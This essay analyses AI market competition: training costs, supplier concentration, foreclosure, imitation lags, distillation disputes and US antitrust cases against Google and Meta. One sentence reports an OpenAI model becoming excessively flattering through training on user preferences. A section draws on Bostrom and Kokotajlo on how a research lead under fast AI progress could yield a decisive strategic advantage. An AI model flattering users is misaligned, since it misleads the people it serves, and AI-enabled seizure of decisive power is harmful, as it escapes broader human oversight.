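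Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are large in dollars but small compared with the market. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and may have spent about $5 billion running its models. In the example with $10 billion of training costs, serving a market of 100 billion tasks would cost one developer $110 billion, or two developers $120 billion between them. One developer is still cheaper, so the market is technically a natural monopoly, but an 8 percent saving is too small to keep a determined rival out.

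This reply is weaker if training costs grow as fast as the market. In another of Amodei's simplified examples, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but the company loses money because it is already spending $10 billion to train the next one. If revenue stopped growing while each new model still cost several times as much as the last, some developers would have to drop out.

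Goldstein and Salib also point out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. They cite an estimate that it halves every eight months. At that rate, a $10 billion training run would cost $1.25 billion two years later. Rivals that can't afford to lead can therefore still enter cheaply by following at a distance. Vipra and Korinek wrote when OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model, but that lead had gone by late 2024.

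Goldstein and Salib say that developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning rather than by learning from users. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts difficult problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, so progress depends on how many good problems and practice environments the developer's engineers can build. User data can also do harm. In 2025, OpenAI found that one of its models had become excessively flattering, which Goldstein and Salib take as a sign of too much training on users' preferences. They accept that user data could matter again for work that models must learn in the physical world, such as an electrician's. It may already matter for agents, because records of where they fail in customers' offices would help a developer decide what to train them on next.

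The answer also depends on the market in question. According to the outline in Coggle's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 report from the think tank RAND examined only the market for pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Goldstein and Salib also set aside chips and cloud computing, where costs are different.

Goldstein and Salib also defend a moderate amount of market power. They read the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, as showing that firms innovate most when they face enough competition to need improvements but can still profit from them for a while. Patents work on the same principle. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be near this point, with about four leading companies that earn high profits for a few months before cheaper models catch up. They would leave the market alone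 for now even if it were a natural monopoly. They especially oppose regulating developers' prices and quality as governments regulate utilities, because even the best experts can't predict which research will pay off. This argument depends on leads staying short, because a lead of many years could reward a company far more than it needed to keep investing.

A company could also become huge without market power. In an illustrative scenario from Goldstein and Salib, world output grows by 10 percent a year and reaches $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion, but competition keeps their profit margins at 1 percent, so each makes a profit of $100 billion. None is economically dominant by output, and each has little profit of its own to expand with. Together they would still do about 6 percent of the world's work, and Goldstein and Salib call them immensely powerful.

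### Prices and entry since 2024

Recent price data look more like competition than monopoly. The price customers pay to use language models through the cloud, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. That is equivalent to halving about once a year. Over the same period, the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453.

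The OECD also counts the developers that offer the best quality available at some price. Their number has grown from two to eight in three years, and they include large technology companies and specialised newcomers. Developers usually stay in this group for only a few months.

But these figures don't measure margins. The price index falls when a developer releases a better model at the old price, and the Lerner index, which is the markup over marginal cost as a share of price, stays the same if costs fall as fast as prices. Customers may also have fewer real choices than the number of developers suggests, because some of the 47 may sell very little, and the OECD found market shares hard to establish. A customer's bill can rise while prices fall, since agents process far more text for each task than chatbots do.

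The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow. Chips and data are concentrated in a few companies, and companies that own several layers of the industry can favour their own products. Developers can also reserve their most capable models for selected customers. Search engines and social media became concentrated in a similar way, so a few years of vigorous competition in AI are limited evidence about the next decade.

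### What suppliers take

Part of what customers pay for AI goes to the companies that make chips and run data centres. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared how concentrated these markets are using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms give an index of 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The last column of the table shows how many equal-sized firms would produce the same index, calculated as 10,000 divided by the index.

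| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing the finest circuits | 10,000 | 1 |

The two lowest figures depend on how one defines the market. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) gives Anthropic 32 percent of businesses' use of models through programming interfaces, OpenAI 25 percent and Google 20 percent, and those three shares alone produce an index above 2,000. The OECD puts the three largest cloud companies at 74 percent of their market in 2023, which implies an index of at least 1,825. Even so, memory, packaging and chipmaking machines are much more concentrated.

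A sole supplier can demand a high price, but the developer doesn't always bear the cost. In the example of the leader with the $10 model, if the price of compute rises from $1 to $2 per task for every developer, the rival has to charge at least $2, so the leader can charge $4 and still keep $2. As long as customers go on buying, they pay for the whole increase. If the price rises to $2 only for the leader, the leader still can't charge more than $3, and its margin falls from $2 to $1. A developer that rents its compute runs this risk when it competes with Google, which designs its own chips.

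A chain of monopolies also reduces the total profit available. With a demand elasticity of 2, a monopolist charges twice its marginal cost. If the chips for a task cost $1 to make, a chip monopolist charges $2 for them, and a developer with a monopoly and no other costs charges its customers $4. A single company that owned both businesses would charge $2, sell four times as much and earn a third more than the two separate companies combined. Suppliers and developers therefore have a reason to merge or buy shares in each other. Amazon, for example, sells compute to Anthropic and owns part of the company.

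Akimitsu argues that the main danger from these bottlenecks is a loss of supply, because most single inputs are such a small part of the final cost that even a large rise in their price adds little to it. That is true of a mineral or a chipmaking machine, but less true of compute as a whole, on which Anthropic spends more than half of its revenue.

### Competing with one's own customers

A developer can try to keep more of the value by selling finished applications as well as models. Anthropic's Claude Code competes with programming tools such as Cursor and Replit, whose makers buy models from Anthropic. Such a developer could give these customers slower responses or later access to new features to get their users to switch to its own product. Economists call this foreclosure, and antitrust law forbids it in some circumstances.

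Foreclosure can easily lose the developer money. Suppose the developer earns $2 on each task it sells to another application company and $5 on each task in its own application. If it gives the other company worse service, some of that company's users leave. The developer loses $2 on each of their tasks and gains $5 on each task that moves to its own application. Assuming the rest go to applications that use other developers' models, it profits only if more than 40 percent of these tasks move to its own application.

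Besanson turned this trade-off into a formal model. One company supplies an AI model to a number of identical application companies and also runs its own application. It first sets an access fee and the quality of service that each company will get. The others decide whether to enter, and then all of them choose their prices and how much work to put into their applications. Customers choose by what economists call a logit rule, under which a better or cheaper product gets a larger share of sales but never all of them. The supplier gives itself better service than its rivals if

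α*m s*ᵤ[(1 − *s*ᵤ) + *s*] > *p*ρη / *q*

The left side is what the supplier gains in its own application, where α is the part of an application's quality that comes from the AI service, *m* is the supplier's profit margin on its application, *s*ᵤ is that application's market share and *s* is each rival's share. The right side is the access revenue at risk, where *p* is the access fee, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, *q* is the quality of service rivals receive and η is how strongly entry responds to that quality. The temptation grows with the profit on the supplier's own application, and is smaller when access fees are high or rivals can easily leave.

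The model's most important assumption is that there is only one supplier. Besanson uses η to represent everything a dissatisfied rival might do, including switching to another developer, and says that a market with three large suppliers needs a fuller model. The flat access fee also matters, because the supplier loses no revenue when a rival loses half its users but stays. Real developers mostly charge application companies by usage, so they would lose revenue on every task a rival no longer handled. The model therefore probably overstates the supplier's temptation to weaken its rivals.

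Besanson also calculates a quality gap for each large developer as an illustration, but the results are hard to reconcile with the formula. The gap should equal the left side minus the right, divided by a cost parameter that Besanson sets to 1. With the values given for Google, the left side can't exceed 0.09, yet the reported gap is 0.27.

As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than it gave competing products. Developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 was getting worse shortly before its successor came out. Anthropic denied that it had deliberately diverted compute, and an ordinary shortage of capacity would have looked the same from outside. An auditor could test for favouritism by sending identical requests through an AI company's own application and its public API at the same time of day. Anthropic also has a strong reason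 to treat business and API customers well, since they provided about 80 percent of its revenue.

Developers can also withhold their best models. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to only about a dozen partners because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, although the partners included Google and Microsoft. In Besanson's model, a developer profits from withholding a superior model for as long as it does so, but in practice the profit would last only until a rival built an equally good one.

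Competition limits bad service just as it limits high prices. An application company that can get $7 of value per task from a rival's model will switch if the leader's price and poor service leave it with less than that. If switching costs the equivalent of $1 a task, the leader can reduce the company's value per task to $6 before it switches. Besanson therefore expects some developers to treat application companies generously at first and give them worse service once those companies have built their products around one model. Software that can send each request to any of several models makes this harder by keeping switching costs low.

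## How competitors copy and catch up

A leading AI company can charge more than its rivals only for what their models can't yet do. The imitation lag, the time between a leader reaching a capability and a rival matching it, therefore limits how much the leader can earn from its lead and how far ahead it can get. The lag depends on what the rival has to copy and whether the rival has enough compute to use it.

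### Imitation in other industries

In 1981, the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first systematic measurements of the cost of imitation. Their data covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of imitating the other 14. On average, an imitator spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long, according to Mansfield's later summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*.

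The cost of copying a product, relative to inventing it, varied widely. For about half of the products, it was either below 40 percent or above 90 percent. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience with similar products. Patents don't disclose such know-how, and they also gave less protection than one might expect. Competitors imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. Firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 percent. The figure was about 30 percent for drugs but only 7 percent for electronics and machinery.

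The 70 percent figure is the length of the imitator's project as a share of the innovator's, not the gap between the two launches. If an innovator spends two years on a product and a competitor starts work on launch day, the competitor will launch about 17 months later. If the competitor guessed what was coming and started a year earlier, it will launch only five months later. AI companies mostly work on the same problems at the same time, so the gaps between their launches can be much shorter than their projects.

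The economist Scherer (2015) points out that would-be imitators first need time to recognise that an innovation is worth copying. He also notes that secrecy protects production processes better than products, because competitors can buy a product and take it apart. A method of training AI is a process, and customers see the model's answers but not how the developer trained it.

### How know-how spreads

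A rival can make the same discovery independently. This takes as long as the research itself, but it is the only way of catching up that could put a follower ahead. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with far less compute than the American leaders, invented a way for models to use less memory and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. However, testing ideas also takes compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Most of the major advances, including the first reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute.

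AI could make rediscovery cheaper by doing the research itself, but it isn't yet good at this. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task. Knowing of a method evidently doesn't mean knowing all the details that make it work. Human researchers at a rival company would have more time and compute than these models had, so the test is only indirect evidence about how long a secret would last.

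Competitors can get ideas, and sometimes code, from published research. They can read a paper the day it appears, but reproducing the result takes months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, several companies released their own within months. Even just learning that something is possible can help rivals decide where to spend their effort.

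Even a company that understood a new method perfectly might need three months to train a model with it. Leaders also read their rivals' papers, so publication helps them as well as the followers. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if everyone had the same algorithms, differences in performance would come mainly from unequal access to compute and data. Equal access to algorithms would make a surprise lead by a small group less likely, but it would help whoever could buy the most chips.

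Researchers who change employers bring unwritten knowledge, such as which experiments failed, and can start using it within weeks. But they move to leading companies as well as away from them, and the richest companies can outbid the rest. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Theft could be the fastest way for a competitor to catch up. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers set during training, would have the whole model, though not the knowledge needed to build the next one. Stolen designs are slower to use. Soviet spies obtained a description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its own until 1949, partly because it first had to build the industry to produce the plutonium. A country that stole a training method but was short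 of chips would have a similar problem.

Rivals can run an open-weight model and train it further from the day it is released, although publishing the weights doesn't reveal the training data or the full method. Some companies can afford to give models away because they profit from something else. Bostrom compares this to a mining company that gains from a new extraction technique, even if others copy it, because the technique makes the company's deposits more valuable. A company that rents out compute similarly benefits when more people have models to run.

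Open releases depend on business decisions that can change. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay praising open models in July 2024. By April 2026, Meta was expected to withhold the weights of its next models, at least at first. Baidu, a Chinese company, moved towards open releases after DeepSeek's success.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The rival gets examples of good work without having to discover how to make a model produce them.

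The data needed for distillation are cheap. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, according to Epoch AI, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. At $15 per million tokens, which Anthropic charged for the output of its mid-priced model in early 2026, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million.

How much a model can learn through distillation depends on its size. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 scored 97 percent and the smallest of these models scored 84 percent. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and the smallest model scored 34 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A small model can therefore learn a narrow skill but can't hold as wide a range of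 knowledge as a large one. Distillation also can't replace all of the trial and error through which models learn to reason in varied settings.

Epoch AI concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can make a follower's compute several times as effective. If distillation tripled that effectiveness, a tenfold disadvantage in compute would shrink to about threefold.

Distillation became a diplomatic dispute between the United States and China in 2026. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models, as Stan (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies said the companies had been doing so "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’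 Siphoned AI Models* (2026). In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. It is indeed common, and American developers use it to make small versions of their own models. But Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones.

Sources still disagree about how much of China's progress is due to distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic has attributed campaigns against Claude to seven laboratories based in China, but neither its figures nor the agencies' measure how much the Chinese models gained, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).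 The venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital credits Chinese companies with excellent researchers and strong models of their own, and thinks distillation shortens the expensive last step from a strong model to a nearly leading one.

The release dates fit the middle view better than the American official's. Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5, and K3 may already score higher than Fable 5 on some benchmarks. Five weeks is very little time to collect a model's answers and train on them, although Moonshot could have trained on answers from earlier Claude models.

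### How long the lag is

The lag between closed and open-weight models depends partly on how one measures it. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag was six months.

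A third method gives a slightly longer lag. According to Epoch AI, the open models were 8 points behind on average, and the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes the lag about seven months. The estimates differ partly because companies release models at irregular intervals, so two models rarely have exactly the same score. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that one must therefore compare the follower with the next better model, the next worse one or a smooth line drawn through them all.

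At the end of April 2026, OpenAI's best model led the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta by 2.7 to 4.2 points, or roughly two to four months by the same conversion. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading model of each. The lag was about 17 months for early chatbots, 8.5 for reasoning models and five to six for agents. This is good evidence that companies now copy new kinds of model faster. However, by the time open models matched the first leading model of an era, the leaders had released better ones.

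Lags in particular skills are similar. The British government's AI institute found that open models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later cybersecurity estimate and a test in which models look at photographs of partly assembled furniture.

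| Comparison | Lag in months | Period or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, many tests | 4 to 7, depending on method | January–May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, agent tasks | 5 to 6 | first half of 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 | August 2026 | Semafor |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
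| Open and closed models, furniture assembly | about 7 | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 | since 2023 | Epoch AI |

These figures probably understate the lag. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, and open models do worse on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The figures also count from a model's release, although the company has the model earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of up to 114 days for Fable 5. If a leader has its model for four months before releasing it, and a rival releases an equally good model four months after that, the rival is eight months behind, less the time it spent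 testing its own model before release.

The leader changed several times in 2026. Fable 5 topped an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis in June. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, although only selected customers could use it. Three weeks later it ranked another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that loses first place within weeks has little time to turn its lead into a lasting advantage. But the rankings don't include models that companies keep to themselves, and these matter most if AI speeds up AI research.

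### Competing on price in 2026

Rivals responded to Anthropic's growth with lower prices as well as better models. As a coding agent, Gemini 4 Neon scored about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at around half the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis. Meta also cut its prices. It entered late and wanted customers, and its advertising business can fund low prices for longer than a company that depends on selling AI can. Those motives could explain the cut without a coalition against Anthropic, though the essay on escape velocity counted it as an early sign of one.

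Open-weight models push prices down in a different way. Any cloud company can run them, so competition drives their price towards the cost of the compute, leaving little or nothing for the developer. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. They think the newest open models can do much of the coding and agent work behind Anthropic's growth.

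Rivals' lower prices don't take all of the leader's customers. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. But the leader can still lose income, because it has to match part of every price cut to keep its customers. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts in the third quarter are consistent with this, although its accounts don't show which rival prompted them.

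### When a short lag is still too long

A lag of a few months matters little at the ordinary pace of AI progress, but it may matter if progress becomes much faster. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the outcome depends on how far ahead the leading project is and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days or weeks, a project with a few months' lead will complete it before the second project starts, but if it takes decades, the same lead makes almost no difference.

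Daniel Kokotajlo extended the argument to cases in between, in which AI speeds up progress for several years. The gap in capability is the lag multiplied by the leader's speed:

gap = lag × speed

If technology develops at ten times its normal speed, a company six months ahead has a lead worth five years of normal progress. It has been suggested that a lead of thirty years could bring a decisive strategic advantage. A company would have that lead if it were three years ahead at ten times normal speed, or under four months ahead at a hundred times.

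The formula is correct, but it is a mistake to assume that the lag stays the same when everyone speeds up, as Kokotajlo explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A lead consists of ideas that the follower lacks. If the follower learns ten times faster, it acquires those ideas in a tenth of the time. A six-month lag then shrinks to 18 days, and the gap is still only six months of progress at the original speed. The gap widens only if the leader keeps adding secrets.

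The table shows what happens after a year at ten times normal speed if the leader starts six months ahead. It assumes that the leader keeps a fixed share of its new ideas secret, and that the follower can use the rest but has no secrets of its own.

| Share of its new ideas the leader keeps secret | Gap after one year, in ordinary progress | Time the follower needs to close it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 18 days |
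| 10 percent | 1.5 years | 2 months |
| 30 percent | 3.5 years | 6 months |

If the leader makes ten years' worth of progress in a year and keeps 10 percent of it, or one year's worth, secret, for example, its lead grows from half a year's worth of progress to 1.5 years' worth. The follower makes nine years' worth of progress annually, so it needs two months to reach the leader's current position. The full five-year gap appears if both companies rely entirely on their own secret research and follow the same path six months apart.

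Kokotajlo still thinks a company that did 30 percent of the important research at the start of such a period would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the example, the company's lead grows each year by three years' worth of normal progress, so it would take almost ten years to build a thirty-year lead. If research ran at a hundred times normal speed, it would take about one year.

In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace gave a reason to doubt that one company's share would be so large at first. Until a project's own AI does most of the work of improving the project, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving about as fast. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, added there that even if a project with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller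 than the world's armed forces. If they are right, a company would find it harder to pull ahead gradually. Christiano accepted that a sudden jump in what the company's AI could do would weaken both arguments.

Leaks could also let competitors catch up. During the industrial revolution, spies and emigrants had decades to learn from whole economies. Kokotajlo thinks they would have far less chance against one company over a few years. Faster research also makes each leak less useful. If the leader works at ten times normal speed and a secret takes a year to reach a rival, the secret arrives ten years out of date by the normal pace of progress. But if leaks and rivals' ability to use them speed up as much as research does, faster research doesn't make leaks less useful.

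Rivals can also speed up their research by using the leader's model. The leader can refuse to sell to AI researchers, but much of their work is ordinary programming, which is hard to tell apart from other customers' work.

Limited compute can help the leader by delaying followers, but it also slows the leader's own progress. If a training run takes three months, a follower needs at least that long to match a new model, however quickly it learns the method. A leader working at ten times normal speed would make two and a half years of ordinary progress in that time. But the leader also has to wait for its own training runs and experiments, and it may not be able to reach that speed unless it finds a way to make them much shorter.

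### What it costs to protect a lead

A leader can try to slow competitors down by publishing less. It would lose few direct sales, but hiring would be harder, because researchers want to build a reputation and, as Bostrom notes, prefer employers who let them publish. A developer can also hide its model's reasoning. Since 2024, OpenAI has shown customers only a summary of the reasoning its reasoning models produce, partly for competitive reasons. This gives distillers less to copy, but it also makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached an answer.

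Keeping the best model internal is a stronger defence, since rivals can't distil a model they can't use. It may also be surprisingly cheap. If Fable 5's 11.4 percent share of spending in the Ramp data held for all of Anthropic's customers, the model would have brought in about $7.4 billion a year at July's run-rate of $65 billion, or roughly $600 million a month. Had Anthropic withheld it, some users would have bought a weaker Claude model instead, reducing the loss, but others would have moved all their spending to a rival selling a better model, increasing it.

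How much a company loses by withholding its best model therefore depends mainly on how far behind its rivals are. While they are two to four months behind, a company that withholds its best model for a year will be selling a worse product than theirs for most of that time. If it were two years ahead, it could withhold the model for a year and still sell the best one on the market. Secrecy is more likely to preserve dominance than to create it, because a company loses least by it when it already has a long lead.

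Usage terms let a developer keep selling its AI while forbidding customers to train competing models, but these terms are hard to enforce. Konwinski recounts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could give worse answers, without telling them, to users who seemed to be training rival systems. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected that they would not know when this was happening. Customers who follow the terms may also buy elsewhere if they can't tell whether they are getting the service they paid for. Sequoia Capital expects new enforcement methods to make distillation slower and more expensive, but not to stop it where a state supports it.

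Konwinski, a computer scientist, proposes a shared research centre to help others keep up with the largest developers. It would have public and charitable funding and enough compute for scientists to work on the most capable models without joining one of a few companies. He accepts that even a well-funded centre would not match the largest developers' budgets, but hopes that having less compute would push its researchers towards methods those companies overlook.

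## What antitrust law can and cannot do

Rivals can catch up with a leading AI company only if they are free to compete with it. A company that is losing its lead could buy the rival that threatens it, or pay customers and suppliers to avoid that rival. Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, forbids many such tactics. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it bans monopolisation by a single company. The Clayton Act of 1914 bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the states and private parties can all sue, and private parties who win receive three times their losses.

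### How a monopolisation case works

The government usually begins by defining a market. Economists ask whether a company that controlled every product in the proposed market could profitably raise prices by about 5 percent. Suppose frontier models cost $1 per task to run and sell for $2. Raising the price to $2.10 would increase the profit on each task from $1 to $1.10, so total profit would rise unless sales fell by more than about 9 percent. If more customers than that would switch to open-weight models, the market must include those models too, which reduces the leader's market share.

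The government must then show that the company has monopoly power in that market. Courts look for a large market share, protected by something that keeps rivals from expanding. In 1945, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 percent was enough to make a monopoly, 60 or 64 percent was doubtful, and 33 percent was certainly too little. Anthropic has 32 percent of businesses' use of models through programming interfaces, which is below the share Hand considered certainly too little. Nvidia is much closer to monopoly power. According to the OECD, it had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors (the chips that train most AI models) in 2023.

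The government must prove exclusionary conduct as well as monopoly power, because monopoly power alone is not an offence. Exclusionary conduct means that the company gained or kept its power by shutting rivals out. A typical example is an exclusive contract that denies rivals most of the available customers. The company can answer that the conduct had a legitimate benefit, such as a safer product. The government must then show that this benefit is a pretext or that the harm to competition outweighs it.

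If the government wins, the judge can prohibit the conduct, make the company share something with its rivals, or order it to sell part of its business. Judges are reluctant to order a sale unless the illegal conduct clearly helped to create the monopoly. The federal government can't obtain a fine in a civil monopolisation case, so it has to rely mainly on these remedies.

### Growth through a better product

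The Supreme Court set out the modern offence of monopolisation in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966). Grinnell and its affiliates had 87 percent of the national market for certain burglar and fire alarm services, which they had gained partly by buying competitors and dividing up territories. The Court ruled against them, but distinguished these methods from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident", which is lawful.

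American antitrust law does not forbid a company from becoming dominant through sales alone. A company that had 95 percent of the market for frontier AI because customers preferred its models would have monopoly power without having broken antitrust law. It could also legally charge monopoly prices, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). The reasoning is that the hope of high profits encourages companies to innovate, and that they would compete less hard if courts punished the winner.

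Several tactics that could turn a lead in AI into dominance are also mostly lawful. A company may undercut its rivals unless it prices below cost and is likely to recover the losses later by raising prices. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), the Supreme Court applied a similar test to companies that outbid rivals for an input, so a developer that bought most of the world's compute and used it profitably would be hard to sue. A company has no general duty to deal with competitors, so it can usually keep its best model to itself. In Davidson's scenario, a company gains a monopoly on frontier AI by automating AI research and buying up compute, and neither step is clearly illegal.

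Regulators and courts also apply antitrust law one market at a time. A company that used its AI to enter every industry and won 20 percent of each would produce a fifth of all output without having a monopoly in any of them.

Google's history shows the difference between winning a market lawfully and keeping it unlawfully. Vaheesan (2026) sharply criticises the company and the courts in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, but accepts that Google first won the search market by making a better tool. Google got into legal trouble over how it kept that market.

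### The Google search case

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google on 20 October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled on 5 August 2024 that it had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. Google handled about 89 percent of American searches in 2020. In 2021, it paid $26.3 billion to companies such as Apple and Samsung, largely to be the default search engine on their products. Mehta accepted that Google's product was the best available. But the contracts contributed to the quality gap by denying rivals the users and data they needed to improve.

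Chatbots had changed the case by the time Mehta had to choose a remedy. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), no witness at the 2023 trial had called chatbots a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Tens of millions of people were by then asking chatbots for information they would once have searched for, though no rival had taken market share from Google. Mehta thought AI might eventually change that, but he also worried that Google could extend its dominance into AI. He wrote that predicting the future was not a judge's strength and that courts should approach remedies with humility.

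Judge Mehta's ruling of 2 September 2025 gave the government much less than it wanted. Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser or its Gemini AI app. It must give qualified competitors some of its search index and user data, and sell them search results while they build their own technology. But it may still pay for default placement, because a ban would have hurt the phone makers and browser developers that rely partly on the payments. It also keeps Chrome and the Android operating system, which Mehta said Google had not used to impose the illegal restraints. The judgment lasts six years, whereas the government had asked for up to ten and Google for three.

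Brennan (2025) objects in *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* that Google can use its search monopoly to become dominant in AI. The Justice Department had at first proposed that Google sell its interests in rival AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. It later dropped the proposal, and Judge Mehta declined even to require Google to report new investments. Google's rise to the top of an AI ranking in October 2026 doesn't settle whether Brennan is right, because default placement does little to make a model better and matters more for how many people use it.

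The two sides could not agree on what the September ruling meant, and Mehta issued the final judgment on 5 December 2025, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). Both sides then appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). That argument is close to the *Grinnell* rule, and the dispute is over whether paying to be the default counts as competition on the merits. The parties asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

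In a separate case over Google's advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema also found illegal monopolies. In a ruling made public in September 2026, she too refused to order a breakup and instead required Google to open the technology to competitors.

### The case against Meta

The FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It argued that Meta had bought the two companies to avoid competing with them, and asked the court to make Meta sell them. The FTC had reviewed both deals at the time and allowed them.

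Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, in which Meta's main competitor was Snapchat. Boasberg found that this market no longer described how people used the apps. Posts from friends took up only 17 percent of Americans' time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram. They spent most of the rest watching videos from strangers, much like those on TikTok and YouTube. When people lost access to Meta's apps, many turned to TikTok and YouTube, and vice versa. Boasberg concluded that Meta had no monopoly in a market that included TikTok.

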